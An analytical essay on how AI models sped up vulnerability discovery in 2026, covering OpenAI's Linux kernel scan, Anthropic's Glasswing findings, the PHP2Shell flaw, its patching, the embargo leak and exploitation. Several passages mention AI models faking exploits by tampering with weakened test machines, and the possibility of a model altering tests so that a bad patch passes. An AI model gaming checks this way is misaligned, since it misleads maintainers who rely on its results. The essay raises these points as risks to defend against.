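PHP, WordPress and the rest are single cases, and researchers publish their successes, so scans of whole programs are a better guide to the general cost of finding flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, gives the most detailed account of such a scan. It covers the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers.

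OpenAI was looking for local privilege escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it (get "root"). They are less dangerous alone than the PHP flaws because the attacker first needs a way in, but intruders often combine the two kinds, as Calif did with WordPress.

The scan ran in stages without people directing each step. "Scout" and "analyst" agents searched for flaws, and later stages checked the candidates, assessed whether they were exploitable and wrote patches. In one run, the system validated 948 flaws and generated patches for them for $1.2 million. It also used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). OpenAI reports that stronger models found more flaws, so the number should rise with the next model, at least until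 the easier flaws run out.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives an average of about $1,280 per flaw. To match that, a specialist who cost $1,000 a day would have to find a kernel flaw, build an exploit for it and draft a patch every day and a quarter, a pace no one keeps up for long. However, the $1.2 million covers only the use of the model, not the salaries of those who built the system. The average is also for a single program whose source code is public and which AI companies know very well. Someone who wanted a particular flaw in a particular product could pay far more or far less.

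Some of these discoveries could have been false, since language models can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. OpenAI's check was strict because the agents had to get root on a test machine, which they could not do with a nonexistent flaw. Taylor's fake exploits show that even this check can fail if a model can tamper with the machine. OpenAI used isolated environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), but isolation alone does not prevent tampering inside the test. The better safeguard is that Linux's maintainers see the reports and can reject any that are wrong.

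Reports also give a larger figure, 1,724, but disagree about what it means. Slashdot, citing Axios, says the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them. Radar Digital says the system reproduced all 1,724 in tests and proposed fixes for 948 "distinct" ones, which suggests that the rest may have been duplicates. Neither account is enough to calculate a false-positive rate, which requires knowing how many of the scouts' suspicions were wrong.

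If Slashdot's version is correct, 55% of the flaws that the system identified were exploitable. Attackers have used only 5 or 6% of known vulnerabilities, according to Michael Daniel's figures. Attackers have had many more exploitable flaws to choose from than they used, at least in programs like Linux, and the effort required may have held them back more than a lack of usable flaws.

Anthropic's project for Mythos Preview is larger and covers many more programs. By the company's count, about 50 partner organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though many fewer may have been fixed. Many of the bugs were ten or twenty years old, and Anthropic's researchers describe one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model also combined four flaws in a web browser to break out of both protective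 layers meant to contain an attack. It built some of its other exploits with no human help.

OpenAI and Anthropic both profit when people believe that their models are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. I would still accept the premise on their evidence, because the flaws are in public programs that other people have to repair, and the Linux kernel's developers would expose an invented list of a thousand flaws within a week.

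### What counts of recorded flaws measure

The public catalogue of vulnerabilities provides a check that does not depend on the AI companies. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, estimates that nearly a quarter of all recorded vulnerabilities came to light in 2026, and 3% in October alone.

*Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database holds about 400,000 entries going back to 1988, and that 13,000 of them were new. That is 3.25%, which agrees with the Foundation's 3%. The database took 37 years to collect its first 300,000 entries and less than ten months to add nearly 100,000 more, which is nearly a quarter of the total.

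October's 3% of the total is high but not far out of line, since a quarter of the total spread over ten months is about 2.5% a month. But Quintin wrote on 23 October. If the 13,000 entries cover only the month up to then, a full month at the same pace would bring about 17,500, or 4.4% of the total, which would be well above average. Either way, the figure for the year is more striking. October's may simply be part of a rising trend, and the two PHP flaws added only two entries to it.

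The same rise appears in a single program, the Linux kernel. TechSpot reported that versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged around 500 recorded vulnerabilities each. The number rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent vulnerabilities.

The number of catalogued Linux flaws can triple without Linux becoming three times as dangerous. An entry means that somebody reported a flaw and somebody else accepted the report. It is counted in the year of the report, even if the bug is 17 years old, so the count can jump entirely because people are looking harder at code that has not changed. Linux developers also give a number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because they cannot know how everyone uses the kernel, so many of the 1,500 flaws would be of little use to an attacker. They adopted that policy in early 2024, before version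 6.9, so it does not explain the rise.

The catalogue can also understate danger. It counts PHP2Shell's four bugs as two entries and omits flaws that criminals or spies keep secret. Kirov reports that the more serious of his two findings received a CVE number in 2024 that was still unpublished when PHP2Shell came out. Anyone counting PHP's public vulnerabilities during those two years would have missed a serious warning about the code that people rushed to patch in October.

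## From a report to a released patch

With AI's help, Calif needed 12 days to show that an attacker could take over a PHP server. PHP's developers then needed 71 days to release a patch. The experts' second premise is that this imbalance is general, because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The evidence supports this premise for open-source projects that depend on a few volunteers, but mostly contradicts it for Mozilla and Microsoft, which both release at least ten times as many fixes a month as in 2025.

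### The stages of a repair

PHP's security team consists of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation, but it works separately from the Foundation. A week before the October release, Daubois, a member of the team, described its procedure in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026).

A report arrives through a private form on GitHub, and someone on the team tries to reproduce the problem by running the reporter's test script on a copy of PHP that includes "sanitizers", tools that flag an error as soon as the program misuses memory. A good report contains the shortest script that triggers the fault, the PHP version and the operating system. But the team may instead get raw output from an AI model, describing a crash that nobody can reproduce. Daubois says ruling out a report like that takes the team as long as confirming a real bug.

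The team then judges how serious the flaw is. That depends on what an attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what the attacker gains, which people reporting flaws most often leave out. A written policy excludes some problems, such as faults in the small web server that comes with PHP.

AI helps a lot in these early stages. OpenAI has given the team access to Daybreak Red, the top tier of a programme restricted to approved defenders. The team uses it to trace a reporter's test case through PHP and check whether the claimed damage is possible. Daybreak Red also identifies reports that reach the same root cause by different routes, as those from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did in August. A person still makes every decision, sets the severity, and writes or reviews every patch.

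Designing the fix is harder to speed up. In the PHP2Shell case, 45 days passed between Calif's report and the proposed fix. Internal review and revision took another 23 days, and the release followed three days later. The 45 days also include triage, and Wiz sent in new attack routes during that period, so they are an upper limit on the design time.

The developers chose to change how PHP enforces its memory limit everywhere, rather than fix only the places the finders had attacked. Only someone who knows the code well can make that choice, because a narrow fix leaves other routes of attack open and a broad one may break working websites. The Foundation is short of such people and is changing how it makes security decisions, which used to depend on consensus, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

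The developers also have to check that the fix breaks nothing else. They run thousands of automatic tests after each change, but the tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. An online shop may have depended for years on an untested quirk of PHP. The developers also support four versions of PHP at once, and a fix has to work in each.

Finally, the team writes an advisory, assigns a CVE number and publishes the patched versions. PHP has issued its own CVE numbers since 2019. Many other projects get theirs through GitHub, where some reviews now take weeks because so many advisories are waiting.

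### How many reports are real

Between 1 July and 14 October the PHP team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports without one, or about one CVE and seven such closures a week. The 106 reports described things that were not vulnerabilities, repeated earlier reports, or could not be reproduced. Roughly one in eight of the team's results was a new vulnerability, but this ratio is approximate because one CVE can settle several reports. Daubois acknowledges a backlog but gives neither its size nor the number of reports that arrived, so it is unclear from these figures whether the team was keeping up.

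The reports from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for flaws with Mythos Preview, appear to be much better. By late May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved that rating. By November the reviewers had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and accepted 94.2%, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

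Anthropic's results differ from PHP's partly because the two count findings differently. PHP's team receives reports from anyone, while Anthropic's reviewers check findings from one company's models. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. PHP's team would close many of those reports.

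VulnCheck, a security company, describes five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but they show that a maintainer still has to do some triage after an outside firm has approved a finding. The maintainer is best placed to know whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the program was meant to withstand that kind of attack.

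The checking also holds up Anthropic. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 17% of them. The firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings on to maintainers. Some of the rest will be duplicates, but the company says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an independent check, in some cases at their request.

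### What became of the flaws Anthropic reported

Anthropic's May update has the figures that best support the warning. The company estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found the low number of patches odd and suspected "something fishy" in the data. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without showing them the details.

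Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a finder publishes a flaw, and many of the reports were recent. Some projects release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed some of those fixes. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that its own reports were adding to their workload.

The later figures help test the first reason. They cover flaws of every severity, so they should be compared with the May total for all flaws. Openwall (2026), which hosts a public security mailing list, archived that total.

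| Flaws and date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical, 22 May 2026 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All severities, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All severities, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between May and November, the share of all flaws that had a patch doubled, while the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

By November, maintainers had known about the original 1,596 flaws for at least 164 days, well over the usual 90. Even if all 629 patches had been for those flaws, only 39% of them would have been fixed. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have been for flaws reported later. Recent reporting cannot explain why flaws from May were still open in November, though it was a fair explanation for unpatched flaws in May.

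The other two reasons are harder to separate. Nobody knows how many unannounced fixes Anthropic has missed. As of May, 1,129 of the 1,596 reports had gone out without an independent check, so maintainers may have been right not to act on some of them. Unread reports explain only part of the backlog, though. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports by November, so at least 3,000 flaws had been acknowledged but had no patch that Anthropic knew of.

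The totals also make the danger look somewhat worse than it is, because maintainers were apparently fixing the serious flaws first. If the two May counts are based on the same definitions, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws but only 2% of the others.

Anthropic also says that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Such an average normally covers only finished repairs, so it leaves out a flaw that has waited five months for attention. The two-week average and the 14% repair rate can both be right if maintainers work quickly once they start but haven't started on most flaws. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

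Schneier's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, since nobody can safely publish the details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. When the company publishes the details, outsiders can check that they match what it recorded earlier. But the fingerprints do not let anyone judge today whether the thousands of unpatched findings are real or serious.

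### Mozilla and Microsoft

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the same Anthropic model and kept up much better. Its Firefox 150 release included fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases in April 2026, about 17 times its usual 2025 rate of 20 to 30 a month. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days over several months, so the April total may reflect what its staff can do in an emergency more than what they can sustain.

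Microsoft's increase has lasted longer. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* reported that the company released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record at the time. The number passed 1,400 in October and was 1,093 in November. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) puts the year's total at more than 5,100, nearly half of it from those two months. A year earlier, Microsoft averaged around 100 a month. The company says AI has helped it both find and fix the flaws.

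Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and Mozilla and Microsoft have increased their fixes by a similar factor. At least at these two companies, the capacity to fix flaws has grown about as fast as the capacity to find them, which is direct evidence against the claim that AI finds flaws faster than people fix them.

However, neither company's figures include the number of known flaws still waiting for a fix, so they don't show whether fixes are keeping up with discoveries. If Microsoft had found 2,000 flaws in November, its backlog would have grown despite the record 1,093 it fixed. The totals also mix minor flaws with serious ones, and Microsoft rated only 63 of November's flaws critical.

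Money is the most obvious difference between these companies and most open-source projects. Mozilla had more than 100 people contributing code to one security effort, while the PHP Foundation has about 15 people, most of them part-time, for all its work.

Mozilla and PHP also differ in who finds the bugs. Outsiders reported only 41 of the 423 bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Its own staff found the rest with tools they had built for Firefox, so they could choose where to search, discard duplicates before a developer saw them, and slow the search if repairs fell behind. PHP's team has to deal with whatever outsiders send and can't slow the reports down.

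Anthropic sees the same pattern among its customers. Companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, without volunteers or coordinated disclosure. The figures are not broken down by severity, so readers cannot tell whether the two groups faced equally difficult repairs.

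Mozilla also spends less effort on deciding whether a bug is dangerous, and generally doesn't build an exploit to find out. If its tools report certain kinds of memory error, it assumes a determined attacker could use the bug and rates it high. This rule would probably have put PHP's out-of-memory flaw near the front of the queue in 2024. It also means fixing some bugs that no attacker could have used, which is easier for an organisation with Mozilla's staff.

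### PHP's November release

PHP's next security release gives a second measure of how long the same small team takes to release a patch, counting from 23 October, when the project warned of the remaining flaw in upload tracking, CVE-2026-115560.

The project decided against another emergency release. The Foundation said an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*. PHP can store a visitor's session data in several formats. Under the conditions quoted in Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), a site had to choose one of two particular formats in its configuration, then switch to a third while running, before it opened the session. Upload tracking also had to be on.

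The October advisory had already recommended turning upload tracking off, so anyone who had done so and kept it off was safe. Everyone else had to wait for the regular release on 19 November, which was due to include the fix. That left 27 days when attackers could read about the flaw but no patched version was available.

The 27 days are not really comparable with the 71 days in the summer, because the earlier count began with a private report and the later one with a public warning. The developers may have known about the new flaw for some time before 23 October. They also chose to wait for the normal schedule, so the 27 days reflect the team's priorities as much as its speed. That decision was reasonable for a flaw that affected so few sites, because another emergency release would have made every PHP administrator drop other work again within days.

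Seyfferth (2026), in *PHP schließt sieben kritische Sicherheitslücken*, counts 17 vulnerabilities fixed in the November release, more than the 15 CVEs the PHP team had published in the fifteen weeks before 14 October. The team must have worked faster or released repairs it had already begun. It also had more to repair, perhaps because PHP2Shell had drawn so many researchers to the same code.

Most websites were not in danger from the flaws rated critical, because these required either a non-default configuration or an uncommon setup, according to *Alert*, a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET (Paločková, 2026). *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases* (Taylor, 2026) reported that ordinary WordPress and Joomla sites were not exposed. The release was more orderly than the one in October because the project announced the half-hour in which the patches would appear and released them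 on the planned date.

But one of the seven critical flaws was the incomplete PHP2Shell fix that Arghire reported, and the developers had reviewed that fix for more than three weeks. A faulty fix can therefore add to the queue. A count of released patches includes both the faulty patches and the ones that correct them.

### Fixes written by AI

If AI can also write the fixes, the warning that it finds flaws faster than people fix them may soon be out of date. AI systems were already doing both in August 2025, at the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military research agency. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43.

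The contest was easier than a maintainer's job in one respect, because the organisers knew what was wrong with each program and could prepare tests to judge the repairs. Maintainers often learn what is wrong only while fixing it, and they have to deal with any problems the patch causes later.

The scale is much larger in 2026. OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel produced patches for 948 flaws in one run, and companies using Claude Security can have it propose a fix for each flaw it finds. These results suggest that writing the fix is no longer the bottleneck. But a generated patch is only a proposal, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures include how many patches developers accepted without changes.

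OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which paid for Calif's audit, has so far helped PHP mainly with the earlier stages. Krazit thinks the collaboration was in some ways a model for security researchers and AI companies until the leak spoiled the release. PHP had some of the best AI help available but still took 71 days to publish the patch. The programme made the second premise look stronger here, because the audit turned up a proven, dangerous flaw much faster than the project could repair it.

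A patch can block one attack without fixing the underlying flaw. Suppose a model finds a flaw, writes an exploit, writes a patch and runs the exploit again. If the exploit fails, the patch appears to work, but a slightly different request may still succeed. Mozilla's system creates a repeatable test for each bug, which is a good way to confirm that the original attack no longer works but cannot rule out other attacks.

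That second check is hard. Even Wiz's researchers, with help from several AI models, wrongly believed that the October fix was complete, so a patch can satisfy both its reviewers and outside specialists and still be incomplete. PHP's rules let a person either write a patch or review someone else's, so this case is weak evidence about whether people or models write better patches.

A model could also make a bad patch look good by changing the test, much as some of October's fake PHP exploits worked only on a weakened test server. To guard against this, a project needs tests the model can't alter and a reviewer who understands the code.

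With AI-written patches, developers do less writing and more reviewing. Reviewing is usually quicker, but it requires the same few people. If only two developers on a project understand its memory management, a hundred draft patches for that code will have to wait for those two, however good the drafts are.

The best way around this limit may be to make fewer but more thorough fixes. Mozilla had received several reports of attackers escaping Firefox's protective "sandbox" by tampering with shared templates, called prototypes, in its more privileged code. Its engineers froze the prototypes so that nothing could change them, rather than repairing each case. When they later read the logs of the AI models they used to find bugs, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and always failed.

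## From a released patch to a protected server

PHP published its patched versions at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but each server stayed vulnerable until somebody installed one. The experts' third premise is that installation takes a long time, and their fourth is that attackers can exploit the delay because they have tools similar to the defenders'. Internet scans support the third premise well. The evidence for the fourth is mixed, because one skilled group apparently used PHP2Shell within three days, while nearly everyone else who tried it seems to have failed.

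### How a fix reaches a server

Firefox can update itself on most people's computers, but PHP can't. Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI security engineer, explained to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the project publishes only source code. Distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat turn the code into packages their users can install. Other publishers put PHP into images, which are bundles containing a program and everything it needs to run, and still others build their own images on top of those, so the server's owner has to wait for all of them.

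Some owners did not know they had PHP. *PHP2Shell and Docker* (Kubisz, 2026) reports that many budgeting apps, wikis and webmail programs contain it with no mention of it. Each Docker image has its own copy of PHP, and its publisher has to rebuild the image before the owner can update. This takes hours or days, depending on the publisher, and for a few popular images a routine rebuild doesn't bring in the fix. On release day, operators had to check whether their systems used PHP, find a fixed package and confirm that the update had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

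PHP also runs the control pages of many devices. The security analyst Sanabria lists old home routers, storage devices and Cisco office equipment among them. Owners of these devices usually have to wait for the manufacturer to release a fix, and it may have stopped supporting the model years ago. Sanabria considers such devices low-risk unless strangers can reach them over the internet.

A scan from the day before the release gives the best measure of how slowly PHP updates spread. Modat, a company that maps internet-connected machines, found 897,379 services running a supported version of PHP. According to Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026), 123,972 of these services, or about 14%, ran one of the newest releases, which were then 26 days old. The share was 25% for PHP 8.5 but only 6.5% for 8.2, the oldest supported version.

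These figures somewhat overstate the delay, because some distributors add security fixes to an older release without changing its version number. Owners also had less reason to hurry in September than in October, when the FBI and several governments were telling them to update. Still, if only one service in seven shows a release that has been out for a month, a week is a very optimistic estimate of how long an ordinary patch takes to spread.

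### What a patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They work out how the code failed before the change, write a request that reaches that code, and test it on an unpatched copy. AI can help with every step. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand used AI tools to turn a published patch for React, a popular tool for building web pages, into an exploit in 30 minutes. Dusch says attackers can now turn patches into exploits much faster than before, even when they have only the finished program and not its source code.

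An exploit for the PHP flaw took longer to build, partly because the fix changed 390 files and most of those changes did not point to a usable attack. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher at Tolmo told CNBC his team had built an exploit in less than a day. That is 30 or 40 times as long as Anand's half-hour, but still far less time than most owners take to install a patch.

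### How the secret got out

Coordinated disclosure is meant to give everyone the patch before attackers can study it. Nearly 100 vendors were preparing for the PHP release under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. The developers finished the fix on 18 October and planned to release it on the 22nd, so the final version had to stay secret for only four days.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, before the patches were released, according to InfoQ and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Whoever made the attempt may have heard about the flaws from someone inside the embargo or found them independently. Independent discovery is quite possible, since three organisations had already found the main flaw with AI.

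The two CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, according to the PHP Foundation. A forum user later said they had broken the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*). Calif also mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread and "accelerated development" of other exploits, Greig reports, citing the Foundation. The Foundation checked several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked.

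Chainguard, a security firm that supplies software images, published fixed versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation accused it of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Attackers could study the fix in Chainguard's images while other PHP users were still waiting for it.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised for the extra stress but defended the decision. Lorenc said that much of the secret was already out and that several security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild by Tuesday night. He said the disclosure guidelines allowed early release in that case, and that Chainguard had told the group immediately and made the images available to everyone. Nils Adermann, who sits on the Foundation's board and wrote its statement, replied that the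 vendors had seen only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws. He also said Chainguard had acted "without any communication with the PHP team". Neither man says exactly who was told or when, so both could be right if Chainguard told other vendors but not PHP's developers.

Adermann's account of the attacks is more convincing, because a day later officials in several countries had still seen no successful attack. Barnes adds that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe could never last.

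Lorenc's better argument was that Chainguard had found the flaw so easily that a criminal could have found it too. One of the original researchers told the firm on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and Chainguard found the flaw that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt. However, Chainguard had been told which program to search, and knowing that a serious flaw exists makes it much easier to keep looking. Six hours of protection for people who used Chainguard's images was also a small gain compared with the risk to everyone else.

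It is hard to tell whether the early images helped any attackers. GreyNoise, which runs sensors that record attacks, logged its first related scan 55 minutes after the images appeared. But the scanner identified itself with one of the CVE numbers that had leaked the previous afternoon, so the scan may have been unrelated to the images.

### Attempts and break-ins

In the ten hours before the announcement, Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. It counted tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by early the next day, according to figures Constantin quotes from Matthew Prince.

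Hardly any of the attacks appear to have worked. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that they had seen no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit" and that his agency had planned for faster attackers.

Researchers soon recorded some successful attacks, but on honeypots, machines they had set up as bait. By 28 October GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 209,276 exploitation attempts and two successes, both from the same internet address. The next day, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) put GreyNoise's count of successes at six or more. GreyNoise confirms an exploitation only when it happens on one of its own vulnerable sensors, so this count does not include real victims. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company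 Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on another set of honeypots, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit.

Early reports of victims were weak. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, relays a startup owner's unconfirmed claim that hackers had used the bug to steal source code and legal documents. Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation as of 26 October.

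Greig's report of 29 October describes a much more serious case. Dream, a security company, said it had recovered an attacker's tools and logs, which recorded break-ins at 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The firewalls, which guard organisations' networks, ran software that included PHP. The attacker used a Chinese search engine to find about 19,000 of these devices, then narrowed the list by country and software version to 240 targets. PHP2Shell gave the attacker limited access, and a second flaw, in Linux, gave full control.

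On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker did nothing except leave a web shell, a small program for getting back in later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. There the attacker got passwords, private keys and a map of the internal network, and probably still had access when Dream published its findings.

Nobody else has confirmed Dream's full account. The US cyber agency CISA declined to comment, and Dream did not name the firewall's manufacturer or say definitively whether the attacks deeper inside the network worked. But Dream had the attacker's logs, which are better evidence than a count of attempts. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who had been tracking PHP2Shell closely, thought the description fitted a Chinese group known for attacking such devices.

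The case is also the best evidence in the PHP story for the fourth premise. Dream found signs that the attacker had installed Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used the Chinese AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Greig does not say what the models did. Still, the attacker had a private exploit tailored to one manufacturer's firewall two or three days after the patch came out. By Michael Daniel's account, that would once have taken months. Attackers with skill and AI can apparently keep up with defenders. Most of the people behind Cloudflare's millions of attempts could not, although they presumably had access to similar models.

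The head of the security firm Trail of Bits says the company has a "production-grade" exploit that works on ordinary servers with their usual protections switched on, according to SC Media UK. The firm has not released it. If someone publishes an equivalent, unskilled attackers will no longer have to build their own.

Server owners had to patch again in November. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported on 23 November that a follow-up flaw had reopened PHP2Shell's attack path. If something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's session data, an attacker who controls the new data could make PHP run code.

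### How many servers are exposed

Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary widely because each source counts something different. Greig reports an analysis by VirusTotal (2026), a Google-owned service for checking suspicious files and addresses, and an estimate by Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Forlini reports Palo Alto Networks' count.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Share at risk |
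|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Internet addresses running PHP | 5.1 million | 758,000 (15%) report an end-of-life version |
| Modat | PHP services | 4.4 million | 3.5 million (79%) on an end-of-life version |
| Modat | Machines offering those services | 1.9 million | 1.4 million (75%) on an end-of-life version |
| Palo Alto Networks | "Potentially vulnerable" instances | 22.6 million | All, by definition |
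| Cisco Talos | Vulnerable PHP systems | Not given | About 50% may never get a patch |

None of these is a count of websites. One address can host thousands of sites, and a large site can use many addresses.

VirusTotal's 15% and Modat's 79% differ mainly because the two sources treat servers that hide their PHP version differently. VirusTotal includes these servers in its total of 5.1 million but cannot count any of them as end-of-life, so 15% is a minimum. Modat's version groups cover all but about 13,000 of its 4.4 million services, so servers with hidden versions barely appear in its figures. Its 79% is probably too high for PHP as a whole, because administrators who hide the version number are likely to be the ones who keep PHP up to date.

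The two companies also disagree about the number of old installations. Modat found 1.4 million machines with an end-of-life version, nearly twice VirusTotal's 758,000 addresses. Such scans are easy to get wrong. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, had to correct an undercount of old versions caused by how a search engine matched short version numbers. After the correction, about three in four services that disclose a version were running PHP 8.1 or older, close to Modat's share.

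Talos's estimate forecasts how many vulnerable systems will stay vulnerable, but Greig does not explain how Talos reached it. Modat's figures provide a rough check. PHP no longer supports versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 but published source-code fixes for them. Those versions account for about 1.2 million of the services in Modat's figures. Another 2.2 million, or 51% of the total, run older versions for which PHP published no fix.

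The close match with Talos's 50% may be a coincidence. Some of those 2.2 million services will get a fix from a distributor that maintains old versions, and 113,000 run PHP 4, which is older than any version known to have the flaws. But many owners of newer versions will never install the patch. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so I think half is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be a third or two-thirds.

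An unpatched server can still be hard to break into, as the failed attempts showed. But owners who have not updated since PHP 7.2 are unlikely to start now, so attackers will have years to improve their exploits.

### The dispute over 90 days of secrecy

Anand thinks AI has made the customary 90 days of secrecy useless. He once reported a flaw that let people buy expensive goods from an online shop for free, and learned that ten other researchers had reported it within six weeks. He argues that if so many honest people can find a flaw that quickly, criminals can too, and secrecy only leaves users uninformed. He wants developers to treat every critical flaw as if attackers were already using it and fix it immediately.

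PHP's experience supports the first part of this, since four organisations found the main flaw within ten weeks. But 67 days passed between Calif's report and the first reported attack attempt. An undetected attack could have happened in that time, but "useless" seems too strong, because the developers wrote most of the fix before any known attempt.

The flaw in Anand's example is also easier to fix than the one in PHP. An online shop runs its own website, so it can repair the flaw for all its customers in an afternoon. PHP's developers had to design a fix that worked on millions of other people's machines. According to the Foundation, each option could have broken existing websites, created new ways to crash servers or forced changes to many independent extensions.

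For a small project like this, a much shorter deadline could do harm. If Calif had given PHP 30 days, the deadline would have passed on 10 September, more than two weeks before the developers had a proposed fix to review. Publishing then would have revealed the flaw to attackers 41 days before users could install a patch. The developers could have rushed out a narrower fix, but even the one they released 71 days after the report was incomplete.

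Deadlines are also meant to put pressure on maintainers, and some need it. PHP's developers gave the out-of-memory flaw top priority only after Calif showed them a working attack. A company with hundreds of engineers and control over its own updates has little excuse for using all 90 days. I would therefore shorten the deadline for such companies and keep it at 90 days for small projects, except when someone finds evidence of a successful attack.

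*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. She calls for disclosure to become a coordinated national and international effort, with governments, software vendors and emergency teams helping to manage patches on a large scale. That would give small projects the help they lack, but more people would know about each flaw before it was made public. The PHP embargo, which involved about 100 vendors, failed only days before it was due to end.

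### Installing patches faster

Filtering is the quickest protection because a website's owner doesn't have to change anything on the server. PHP's developers helped Cloudflare and other firewall vendors prepare rules before the release. PHP2Shell attacks can look very different from ordinary visits. In the first successful attack that GreyNoise recorded, the attacker sent nine requests totalling 5.8 megabytes in 17 seconds, and the web server then ran the attacker's commands.

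But filters protect only the sites behind them, and an attacker may find a version of the attack that the rules miss. Filters would probably not have helped Dream's victims, whose vulnerable machines were themselves firewalls at the edge of the network. Filters are best used to gain a few days to patch.

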